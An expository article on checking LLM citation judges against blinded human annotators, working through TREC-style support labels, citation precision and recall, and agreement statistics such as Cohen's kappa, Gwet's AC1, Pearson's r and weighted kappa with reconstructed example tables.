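# Validating an LLM judge of citation quality against blinded human annotators

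## Citation judges and how they are checked

Search engines and research assistants built on large language models answer questions and cite sources for their sentences. Readers can use the sources to check the answer, but a credible-looking citation can lead to a page that does not contain the claim. Checking by hand is slow, and a comparison of several systems produces thousands of citations, so researchers now use another language model, called a citation judge, for most of the work. They give the judge a statement and the source cited for it, and ask whether the source supports the statement.

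A citation judge grades claim-citation pairs, each made up of one statement in an answer and one source, or one passage of a source, cited for it. The judge grades support, meaning whether the passage backs the claim, based only on the two texts. A false claim is fully supported if the source makes the same mistake, and the model may have written a supported claim from memory and added the source afterwards.

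Judges also make errors, so researchers usually compare a sample of a judge's labels with labels from people before relying on it. The value of that comparison depends on exactly what the judge did.

### One pair, from answer to label

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies its human assessors. In 2024, one TREC track had competing systems answer questions with citations. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how OpenAI's GPT-4o and the NIST assessors graded those citations. One question was how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. A sentence in one answer says that John Mayer was eleven years older than Swift, that the age gap and his reputation as a playboy reportedly strained the relationship,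 and that she felt taken advantage of. The sentence cites three passages.

Grading starts with dividing the answer into claims. TREC requires entrants to submit answers already divided into sentences, each with its list of passages. Free-form reports are harder to divide. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a parser that works from the report's formatting and lets a citation at the end of a passage count for all the uncited sentences before it. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a benchmark for report-writing agents, a language model extracts the statements with their web addresses and drops duplicates. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a finer division into atomic claims, which each make one assertion. The choice of unit changes the result. The Mayer sentence can be partly supported when graded whole, but splitting it into separate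 assertions would yield some clear passes and some clear failures.

The grading software then needs the text of the cited source. TREC entrants cite from a fixed collection of about 113.5 million passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, so the software doesn't have to download anything. On the live web, it has to download the page and extract the text, and it may run into an error code or a paywall.

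A whole page is often too long to grade against, so the software also selects a passage. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) used older graders, most of which took no more than 512 words, and cut each page into chunks of at most 150 words. Onweller and colleagues keep the first 5,000 characters when they test whether a page is on topic. Any such cut can lose evidence, because a sentence that is left out cannot count as support. The TREC organisers graded only the first passage cited for each sentence so that they could cover more topics, which meant that the Mayer sentence's second and third citations did not count.

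GPT-4o then received the sentence, that first passage and a short instruction. The instruction warns that fluent text can hide slight inaccuracies, suggests putting "according to the citation" in front of the statement to see whether the result is accurate, and asks for one of three labels:

- full support, if the citation supports all of the information in the statement;
- partial support, if it supports some parts and not others;
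- no support, if it supports no part.

GPT-4o and the human assessor both chose partial support. That looks right, because the passage, as Thakur and colleagues quote it, mentions the age gap and the "notorious playboy" but not strain or how Swift felt.

Other judges use different scales. *DeepResearch Bench* uses a yes-or-no judgment. Onweller and colleagues give 1 when the source supports or is consistent with the facts and 0 when it contradicts them, lacks them or leaves the matter uncertain, so a half-supported sentence has no label of its own. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) have annotators rate citations from 1 to 5, taking into account what else the system could have cited. In their example, a sentence on inertia cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the sentence, but the retrieved passages also included a physics textbook.

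### From labels to a score

Thakur and colleagues score an answer by turning the labels into weights: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, and 0 for none. Citation precision is the sum of the weights divided by the number of citations graded. Citation recall is the same sum divided by the number of sentences in the answer, with or without citations.

The opening sentence of the Swift answer, about the general influence of her age, has no citation. The Mayer sentence has partial support. A third sentence, which says that the relationship inspired the song "Dear John", has full support.

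Precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

Recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Precision falls when a system cites passages that do not help, and recall falls when it leaves sentences uncited. If every sentence has a citation and the judge grades one per sentence, the two numbers are equal. One TREC entry scored 0.698 on precision and 0.445 on recall, about what one would expect if a third of its sentences had no citation. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) keep the labels, the weights and the one-passage rule in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, and use the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B as the automatic judge.

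But papers define "precision" and "recall" differently. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) does not use a half weight. It counts a partly supporting citation in full if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone; otherwise the citation counts for nothing. If the graded passages were the only citations, the three Swift sentences would score 0.5 on precision and 0.33 on recall by that rule. Under the precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, a snippet is relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. By that standard both citations pass, and precision is 1. The same labels therefore give a precision of 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the definition.

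The methods also differ in how they treat uncited sentences. TREC counts every one as unsupported. Liu and colleagues want a source for any statement about the external world, including "The Pope is Catholic". *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a separate prompt to determine whether an uncited sentence needs a citation, and exempts introductory phrases and summaries of claims already cited. If the opening Swift sentence were exempt, recall under the TREC weights would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

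### Existence, access, topic and support

A published figure for "citation accuracy" may measure whether the source exists, whether it opens, whether it is on topic, or whether it supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) deals with whether sources exist, and treats a real source that does not contain the claim as a separate problem. A page that fails to open may still exist, so the failure is not evidence that the source was invented. Specialist fields can require other checks. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, has separate labels for a citation's existence, fidelity and applicability.

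Citations can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another. Onweller and colleagues asked the last three questions about citations from 14 models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link worked and 93.7% of the citations were on topic, but only 47.7% passed the check of facts against the source. For each frontier model in the study, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of citations were relevant, while the share that passed the fact check ranged from 39% to 77%. A judge's agreement with people about relevance is therefore very little evidence that it can assess support, and a validation result applies only to the question the annotators answered.

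### Where the method came from

The "according to" test predates the LLM judges. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a standard for human raters, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence *s* passes against a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s". Raters first saw the sentence without the source and said whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and answered yes or no to whether it fully supported everything in the sentence. Five people rated each item because some cases are hard to judge. For example, a source might give George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. Under AIS, that source supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, but the rater has to do the subtraction.

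In early 2023, Liu and colleagues applied the test to commercial products. Their 34 annotators graded four generative search engines on 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Grading each response with citations took about four minutes and cost a dollar, which is manageable for one audit but impractical for a developer who wants a new score every week.

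*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated citation grading the same year with a benchmark called ALCE. ALCE uses a natural language inference model, a network trained to decide whether one text entails another. The model returns 1 if the cited passages entail the statement and 0 if they do not. It has no label for partial support, and when Gao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, the results were poor. General-purpose language models now do much of this grading, with prompts like the one given to GPT-4o.

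### Checking a judge against people

A validation study begins with a sample of pairs that the judge has labelled or will label. Researchers can draw the sample at random or stratify it. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures, used 200 stratified items for each labelling task. Stratifying can bring in enough rare cases to count, but the sample may then have a higher proportion of bad citations than the answers it came from.

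The researchers then blind the annotators by hiding the judge's verdicts from them. They can also hide which system wrote the answer and which hypothesis is being tested. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their fact-checking judge through manual review of 50 to 100 of its judgments. This is a looser check, because a reviewer who starts from a verdict may simply agree with it.

People then label the same pairs using the same definitions. *Verified Misguidance* used three annotators per item and took the majority label, while many studies use only one annotator. The resulting reference labels stand in for the truth, but they contain mistakes too.

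The researchers then cross-tabulate the two sets of labels, counting how often each judge label occurs with each human label, and compute an agreement statistic. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that the choice of statistic depends on the type of label. Researchers usually use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, for categories and a correlation for continuous scores.

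The last step is to check agreement against a threshold, preferably one fixed in advance. The pre-registered plan of *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) required at least 90% agreement before the judge could be used at scale. Thresholds are conventions and vary between studies. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a study of errors in machine-written bibliography entries, reports a kappa of 0.67 and acknowledges that this is below the customary 0.70. *Verified Misguidance* used a threshold of 0.667, which the same result would have met.

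When the labels come down to supported or unsupported, the cross-tabulation has four cells. A flag is a verdict that a citation does not support its claim. Gao and colleagues had annotators grade outputs from three systems on 100 sampled questions, and the figures they report are enough to rebuild the table for their citation-recall grader. It looks like this for every 1,000 statements:

| | People: unsupported | People: supported | Total |
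|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 370 | 69 | 439 |
| Judge passes | 80 | 481 | 561 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Three rates describe it. The base rate is the share of items that are unsupported, here 450 in 1,000, or 45%. The catch rate is the share of unsupported items that the judge flags, 370 of 450, or 82%. The false-flag rate is the share of supported items that it flags by mistake, 69 of 550, or 13%. (ALCE grades a statement against all its citations together, so each item is a little larger than a single pair.)

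The proportion of unsupported statements can be calculated from three figures that Gao and colleagues report: the grader matched the annotators on 85.1% of statements, caught 82.3% of the unsupported ones, and was right in 84.2% of its flags. If *b* is the share of statements that the annotators marked unsupported, the grader's misses are 0.177*b* of all statements. Its correct flags are 0.823*b*, and since these make up 84.2% of all flags, its false flags are 0.154*b*. Misses and false flags add up to the 14.9% of statements on which the grader and annotators disagreed, so 0.331*b* = 0.149 and *b* is 0.45. The resulting table of grader and annotator labels gives a kappa of 0.698, the same value the paper reports.

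The judge did worse on ALCE's other task, spotting irrelevant citations. About 35% of the citations were irrelevant, and the judge caught 76% of those but also flagged 21% of the relevant ones. By the same arithmetic, a third of its flags were wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the missing label for partial support, without which the judge rejects citations that people accept as helpful.

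A three-way scale has to be reduced to two categories to fit a two-by-two table, and the base rate depends on which categories are merged. Zhang and colleagues used 12,681 human-labelled pairs from the 2023 audit, of which 6,616 had full support, 1,445 partial and 4,620 none. Unsupported citations make up 36% of that set if partial support counts as support, and 48% if it does not.

Gao and colleagues also compared average scores. On one set of questions, annotators gave ChatGPT's answers a citation recall of 74.7, and the automatic grader gave them 75.3. When ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the grader picked the one it scored highest, the annotators' average rose to 79.3 and the grader's to 83.9. Selecting by the grader's score produced better answers but also favored answers that the grader overrated.

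## Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same label. In a two-by-two table, it is the sum of the two cells where the labels match, divided by the total. For Gao and colleagues' grader, it is 85.1%. Exact agreement is easy to compute and explain, but it can be very high even for a judge that does no checking.

### Why high agreement can mean little

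Suppose human annotators find 95 of 100 citations sound. A judge that approves every citation without reading it would agree with them on 95. It would pass a 90% agreement threshold, like the one in the pre-registered plan of *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, even though it misses all five bad citations.

The same thing happens between people. In an example from the medical teaching text *Reliability and measurement error*, two radiologists read the same 200 films, and each calls five of them abnormal. They agree on 190 films, or 95%, but they never call the same film abnormal. In another teaching text, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, an observer who always answers "no" agrees with a colleague on 80% of subjects, as often as an observer who uses both answers. A third observer, whose answers are unrelated to the colleague's, still agrees with the colleague on 68%.

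Exact agreement is hard to interpret without the base rate of bad citations. If half the citations in a sample are bad, a judge that scores 92% does much better than one that approves everything, which would score 50%. But if only 5% are bad, approving everything scores 95%, and the same judge does worse.

Exact agreement also depends on how many labels there are. Take an invented sample of 100 citations that people and a judge have both graded on a three-way scale:

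| | Judge: full | Judge: partial | Judge: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: full | 62 | 6 | 2 | 70 |
| People: partial | 6 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| People: none | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 23 | 7 | 100 |

The labels match on 62 + 12 + 3 = 77 citations. Counting partial support as support removes the 12 disagreements between "full" and "partial" and raises agreement to 89%. Counting it as a failure removes the seven between "partial" and "none" and raises agreement to 84%. Merging labels can never lower exact agreement, because labels that matched before still match afterwards. A judge with 89% agreement on two labels may therefore be no better than one with 77% on three.

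### Subtracting the agreement to expect by chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960, in *A coefficient of agreement for nominal scales*, as a way to allow for this. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, sets out the formula alongside several rivals:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

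Observed agreement is exact agreement. Expected agreement is what two raters would reach if each used the labels as often as they actually did but chose independently of the other. If people flag a share *b* of the citations and the judge flags a share *q*, expected agreement is *b* × *q*, the share both would flag, plus (1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*), the share both would pass.

The top of the fraction is the agreement achieved beyond the expected agreement, and the bottom is the most that could be achieved beyond it. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as raters who label independently would, and negative when they agree less often than that. The judge that approves everything has *q* = 0, so its expected agreement is 0.95 × 1 = 95%. Its observed agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. The two radiologists have a kappa of −0.03.

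A table of real results from *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the calculation. The researchers studied AI systems that read research papers and write answers with citations. They took 300 cited sentences from these answers and had several automatic verifiers decide whether each cited passage supported its sentence. The verifiers included GPT-4o and AttrScore, a small model trained to check attribution. Both are machines, so comparing them cannot show which one is right, but the arithmetic is the same as for an LLM judge and a human annotator.

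Goo and colleagues report that AttrScore passed 95.7% of the citations, that GPT-4o passed 93.3%, and that the two agreed on 92.3%. In whole citations, that is 287, 280 and 277. If *a* citations passed both verifiers, then 287 − *a* passed only AttrScore and 280 − *a* passed only GPT-4o. Those two groups make up the 23 disagreements, so *a* is 272. The rest of the table follows:

| | GPT-4o passes | GPT-4o flags | Total |
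|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore passes | 272 | 15 | 287 |
| AttrScore flags | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 280 | 20 | 300 |

If two verifiers with these totals judged independently, we would expect them to both pass 287 × 280 / 300 = 267.9 citations and both flag 13 × 20 / 300 = 0.9. That is 268.7 matches, or 89.6%, so agreement at this level does not show that they respond to the same features of a citation. They actually matched on 277, which is 8.3 more than expected by chance out of a possible 31.3, giving a kappa of 0.26.

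Gao and colleagues' grader had lower exact agreement but a much higher kappa, 0.70. Nearly half of the statements it graded were unsupported, so the label frequencies alone would produce only about 51% agreement, well below what was observed.

Merging labels can also raise exact agreement while lowering kappa, so if a paper reports only the merged result, its kappa depends on which labels were merged. In the invented three-way table, kappa is 0.50. Counting partial support as support raises exact agreement from 77% to 89% but lowers kappa to 0.29, because kappa then depends on the ten citations that people marked "none", and the judge gave that label to only three of them. Counting partial support as a failure raises kappa to 0.62, because this judge is fairly good at telling full support from anything less.

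### Four figures from one table

The Goo table gives at least two more summaries. One is class-specific agreement, which measures agreement separately for each label. For flags, it is twice the number of citations that both verifiers flagged, divided by the total number of flags they issued between them:

agreement on flags = (2 × 5) / (13 + 20) = 0.30

If we choose one of those 33 flags at random, there is a 30% chance that the other verifier flagged the same citation. The same calculation for passes gives (2 × 272) / (287 + 280) = 0.96. Goo and colleagues call these proportions negative-specific and positive-specific agreement.

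The other is AC1, which Gwet proposed as a replacement for kappa. It uses the same fraction but calculates expected agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of citations that the two raters flag. Here *p* is 33 / 600, or 5.5%, so expected agreement is 2 × 0.055 × 0.945 = 10.4%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 277 / 300 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.923 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) | 0.26 |
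| Gwet's AC1 | (0.923 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104) | 0.91 |
| Agreement on flags | 10 / 33 | 0.30 |

Kappa and AC1 are computed from the same 277 matches, but they differ by 0.65 because expected chance agreement is 89.6% under kappa and 10.4% under AC1.

Gaps like this occur in practice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human raters for a legal research product, using a scale from 1 to 4. Their GPT-4o judge matched the human ratings exactly 56% of the time. Its kappa was 0.35, but it scored 0.78 on one version of AC2, an extension of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Someone choosing a judge would probably react very differently to these two scores. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues recommend AC2 when ratings are heavily skewed toward one end.

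Agreement on flags is the easiest of the four measures to relate to what a user of the flags would experience, but it can be low. Goo and colleagues also ran DeBERTa-NLI, a strict natural language inference model, on the 300 citations. Agreement on flags was between 0.27 and 0.30 for the three pairs of verifiers. They conclude that the verifiers disagree about what to flag and that no single set of flags is trustworthy.

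Reconstructing the cells in the same way shows that these similar numbers have different causes. DeBERTa flagged 53 citations, including nine of the 13 that AttrScore flagged. Even if it had flagged all 13, agreement on flags would have been only 26 / 66 = 0.39, so the observed 0.27 mostly reflects the difference in how many citations the two verifiers flag. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged 13 and 20 citations, so their score could have been as high as 0.79. It was only 0.30, so the disagreement between these two comes from flagging different citations.

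Goo and colleagues write that 60 to 80% of the citations one verifier flags pass another. The reconstructed tables roughly support this for four of the six comparisons, but DeBERTa passed only 31% of the citations AttrScore flagged and 45% of those GPT-4o flagged. Readers can calculate these rates if a paper prints the four cells of each table, but not from a single coefficient.

### How kappa moves with the base rate

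Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad citations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and is run on collections that differ only in how many bad citations they contain. In a collection of 1,000 citations, 100 of them bad, it catches 80 bad citations and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 good ones. It labels 935 citations correctly, so exact agreement is 0.935. It flags 125 in all, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.80, and kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 0.68.

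With only 20 bad citations in the 1,000, the judge catches 16, misses 4 and wrongly flags 49. Exact agreement rises slightly, to 94.7%. Expected agreement rises much more, to 91.8%, and kappa falls to 0.36. The table adds a collection in which half the citations are bad:

| Base rate | Exact agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 94% |
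| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 64% |
| 2% | 94.7% | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 25% |

The reason is visible if kappa is written in terms of the judge's two error rates. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c*, false-flag rate *f* and *q* again the share of citations the judge flags,

kappa = 2*b*(1 − *b*)(*c* − *f*) / [*b*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *b*)]

When half the citations are bad, this reduces to *c* − *f*, here 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. As bad citations become rarer, the numerator shrinks toward zero but the denominator does not, because the judge still flags about 5% of the good citations. Any judge that sometimes flags good citations will therefore have a kappa near zero if bad ones are rare enough. Gwet derives the same result for two raters who both make mistakes.

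Stratifying a sample can change kappa by changing the proportion of bad citations. This judge gets a kappa of 0.75 on a validation set where half the citations are bad, but 0.36 if only 2% are bad in the answers it will later grade. Both figures are correct because kappa depends on the sample as well as the judge. Comparing kappas from samples with different base rates can therefore rank the worse judge first.

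Kappa also combines two kinds of error that may not matter equally. Goo and colleagues tested their verifiers on 208 scientific claims with human labels, about a third of them unsupported. GPT-4o caught 92% of the unsupported claims but also flagged 54% of the supported ones. AttrScore caught 54% of the unsupported claims and flagged 10% of the supported ones, and it had the higher kappa, 0.46 against 0.31. A publisher that wants to find every bad citation and has staff to review the flags might still prefer GPT-4o.

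### The dispute over low kappa

Two raters can agree on nearly every item and still get a poor kappa if almost all the items belong to one category. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described this as a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example in which two rheumatologists compare 46 pairs of radiographs for signs that a disease has progressed. They agree on 38 of the 46 pairs in both versions of the example, but kappa is 0.63 when about 37% of cases show progression and lower when 80% do.

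Feinstein and Cicchetti also pointed out that, for the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters use the labels at different rates. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) confirms this mathematically. Suppose a judge and a human both pass 70 of 100 citations, both flag 10 and disagree on 20. If each flags 10 of the disputed citations, kappa is 0.375. If the judge flags all 20, kappa is 0.41. Yet in the first case the judge and the human both flag 20% of citations, while in the second the judge flags 30% and the human 10%. A researcher estimating how common bad citations are would much rather have the first judge.

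Gwet makes the fullest case that a low kappa on skewed labels is an artefact. In his example, two raters classify 125 people as plus or minus. They agree that 118 are plus and disagree on the other seven, with one rater calling two of them minus and the second rater calling the remaining five minus. Agreement is 94.4%, but kappa is −0.02 and Scott's pi, a similar statistic that pools the two raters' label frequencies, is −0.03. Gwet considers these values incompatible with such high agreement.

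He blames the way both statistics calculate expected agreement, which treats every rating as if it could be a guess. He instead assumes that a rater sometimes doesn't know the answer and picks one of two labels at random, and is otherwise certain and correct. Under this assumption, chance agreement can happen only when at least one rater is guessing, and it happens in half of those cases.

Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the labels. Raters who always guessed would use each label about half the time, so he treats a more even split of labels as a sign of more guessing. His measure of guessing, 4*p*(1 − *p*), is 1 when raters use both labels equally and 0 when they use only one. The expected agreement in AC1 is half of this measure.

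Gwet then simulated raters who behave this way, with 95% of items in one category and each rater guessing 5% of the time. The true reliability, as he defines it, is 0.95. AC1 came within 1% of it on average, while kappa fell short by 32 to 39%.

The drawback of this approach is that a judge can score well by approving everything. If 95 of 100 citations are sound, such a judge has an AC1 of 0.95, the same score as the two radiologists who never agree on an abnormal film. Because nearly all the labels are the same, the formula's estimate of guessing is close to zero, and the agreement gets nearly full credit. In Gwet's own example, the raters used the minus label seven times but never for the same person. They may be reliable at recognising the plus category, but the table contains no evidence that they can recognise the minus one.

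Under Gwet's assumptions, each of his simulated raters would give the rare label to 7.25% of items, and when one did, the other would agree about 66% of the time. Kappa for these raters is about 0.64. The 0.95 figure is a better measure of how rarely the raters guess, but kappa is much closer to the chance that a second rater would confirm the rare label.

Vach and Gerke (2023) compare the two coefficients in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. When there is no association between the raters, kappa is 0, while AC1 can be positive or negative. For a fixed level of agreement, moving the labels further from an even split lowers kappa and raises AC1. They therefore warn against applying the usual verbal grades for kappa, such as "substantial", to AC1 values. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats the warning, although it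 lists AC1's lower sensitivity to skewed data as an advantage.

The case for kappa is stronger for citation judges in one respect, because people use them to find bad citations, which are rare, and AC1 gives little weight to a rare category. At a base rate of 2%, three-quarters of the flags from the judge described above are wrong. Its kappa of 0.36 is at least a sign of a problem that would be easy to miss from its AC1 of 0.94.

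But a low kappa doesn't show that a judge is bad, either. A judge that catches 99% of bad citations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones is excellent by most standards, but its kappa is only 0.16 when one citation in 1,000 is bad. Kappa is low because over 90% of the judge's flags are false alarms, which is due as much to the rarity of bad citations as to the judge. In a small sample with only two or three bad citations, a low kappa may also be due to chance, because there are too few to measure reliably how well the judge catches them.

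Goo and colleagues correctly say that the base rate depresses kappa in their data, and they report AC1 next to it. But they find an agreement on flags of 0.30, which is much closer to the kappa of 0.26 than to the AC1 of 0.91. The low kappa was therefore less misleading than AC1 for their question, which was whether different verifiers flag the same citations. The kappa estimate is rough, however, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.48.

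### Ten legal citations

A study of legal citations shows that neither coefficient is much use when there are too few items. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether language models detect when a real court case does not support the statement that cites it. The citations came from court opinions in CLERC and legal briefs in BriefMe. Verma left some unchanged and counted them as sound, then altered others and counted them as bad. The alterations either substituted a different case or changed only the page number within the right case.

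An altered citation might still support its statement by accident, so three legal analysts checked a sample without seeing the expected labels. Each labelled 23 citations from each collection, including ten that all three labelled. They all agreed on eight of the ten shared citations from BriefMe. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.07, and AC1 was 0.85. Verma attributes the low kappa to skewed labels and takes the AC1 as a sign of genuine agreement.

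The published figures are enough to reconstruct the votes. The analysts were unanimous on eight citations and split two to one on the other two. On a split citation, one of the three pairs of analysts agrees, so the average agreement between pairs is (8 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.867. In Fleiss' kappa, expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the votes. Both published coefficients fit only if 28 of the 30 votes went to one label and two to the other.

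Expected agreement = (28/30)² + (2/30)² = 0.876

Fleiss' kappa = (0.867 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) = −0.07

AC1 = (0.867 − 0.124) / (1 − 0.124) = 0.85

The two minority votes were for different citations, so no citation got the less common label from more than one analyst. The ten citations therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the analysts could agree on that label. Kappa is also extremely unstable here. If the other two analysts had agreed with the dissenter on one of the split citations, Fleiss' kappa would have risen from −0.07 to 0.71. AC1 would have moved only from 0.85 to 0.91, but its stability doesn't show that the analysts could agree on the less common label.

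It is unclear what the ten citations were. Verma's appendix puts seven of them in the "Medium" category, where the replacement is another case cited in the same document, but according to the main text, BriefMe lacks the context needed to create that category.

The same analysts were unanimous on nine of the ten CLERC citations, giving a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 and an AC1 of 0.88. Their votes split 19 to 11, and all the analysts gave six citations one label and three the other. The large difference in kappa between the collections comes mainly from which citations were sampled. The larger samples of 23 give somewhat better evidence that the altered citations were bad. The analysts' labels matched the expected ones 88% of the time on CLERC and 84% on BriefMe, although one analyst matched only 70% on BriefMe.

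Verma tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reported the catch rate and false-flag rate separately, which avoids most of these problems. All 14 caught at least 93% of the citations in which an unrelated case had replaced the right one. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. False-flag rates ranged from 4 to 52%. A judge's agreement with people therefore depends on how subtle the bad citations are, as well as how common.

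The mistakes also conflict with Gwet's assumption that a rater who isn't guessing is right. In one altered citation, a passage quotes a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the cited page is about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the case "explicitly says" something similar. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations that it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page contained supporting text that was not there. Two judges that both make these confident, systematic errors will often agree, and AC1 cannot distinguish that agreement from agreement on the right answer.

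Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to check quotations and to judge the cited page rather than the whole case. With it, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions, up from 55.5%, but its false-flag rate rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. The effect on kappa depends on the base rate. If half the citations are bad, the stricter prompt raises kappa from 0.44 to 0.52. If 5% are bad, it lowers kappa from 0.24 to 0.22, and exact agreement drops from 87% to 82%. A team that picked its prompt by kappa would therefore choose the stricter one on a balanced test set and the original on a sample with few bad citations.

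## Pearson correlation and weighted kappa for graded scores

Exact agreement and ordinary kappa treat all disagreements alike. If a person rates a citation 5 out of 5, a judge's score of 4 counts as the same error as a score of 1. Researchers who use graded scales therefore often report a correlation, weighted kappa, or both. Scores that are consistently too high or too low reduce weighted kappa but not correlation.

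### Pearson's r

Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If *x* is the human score for a citation, *y* is the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, then

r = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

A citation adds to the numerator if both scores are above their own averages or both are below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other is below. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. If all the points lie on a rising line, r is 1.

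The formula for r uses only distances from each rater's own average, so a constant difference between the raters has no effect. Suppose people give five citations 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and a judge gives them 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The averages are 3.6 and 2.6, but both sets of scores have the same distances from their average (1.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.6), so r is exactly 1. Yet the judge never gives the same score as the people, so exact agreement is 0. Expected agreement is 20%, which makes kappa (0 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = −0.25. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change r either. A judge that gives 1, 2 and 3 where people give 1, 3 and 5 also has an r of 1.

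A constant shift does little harm if a team only uses the judge to find which of two systems has the higher average score. It matters much more if the team counts every citation scored 4 or above as good. In the example, people would pass three of the five citations and the judge would pass one.

An LLM judge's average score can differ greatly from the human average. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small open-weight models with human ratings. LLaMA-3-8B had an r of 0.275 with the human ratings and scored 23 points above them on average, while Qwen2.5-7B had an r of 0.340 and scored 9.5 points above them. Subtracting these differences from each model's scores would leave both correlations unchanged. The two models also correlated better with each other, at 0.531, than either did with people.

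*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends the Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between two raters' scores against the average of the two. In one of its examples, the plot shows overestimation at low values and underestimation at high ones. This pattern is hard to see in an ordinary scatterplot of the same data, and the Spearman correlation (Pearson's r computed on ranks) is 0.94.

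### Weighted kappa

Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968 for categories where some disagreements are worse than others. It is easiest to write in terms of disagreement:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The researcher chooses a penalty for each size of disagreement. Quadratic weights square the number of levels between the two scores, so the penalty is 1 for a difference of one level, 4 for two levels and 9 for three. With linear weights, the penalties are 1, 2 and 3. Observed disagreement is the average penalty over the citations. Expected disagreement is the average penalty if we pair every human score with every judge score, as though the two raters had scored independently. If the penalty is 1 for every disagreement, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

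In the five-citation example, every judge score is one level too low, so observed disagreement is 1. Pairing every human score with every judge score gives an average squared difference of 3.08. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.08, or 0.68, which gives the judge partial credit for near misses.

We can see the effect of the shift by writing both statistics in terms of the variances *s*ₓ² and *s*ᵧ² and the covariance *s*ₓᵧ, which measures how the two scores vary together:

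r = *s*ₓᵧ / (*s*ₓ*s*ᵧ)

quadratic-weighted kappa = 2*s*ₓᵧ / [*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

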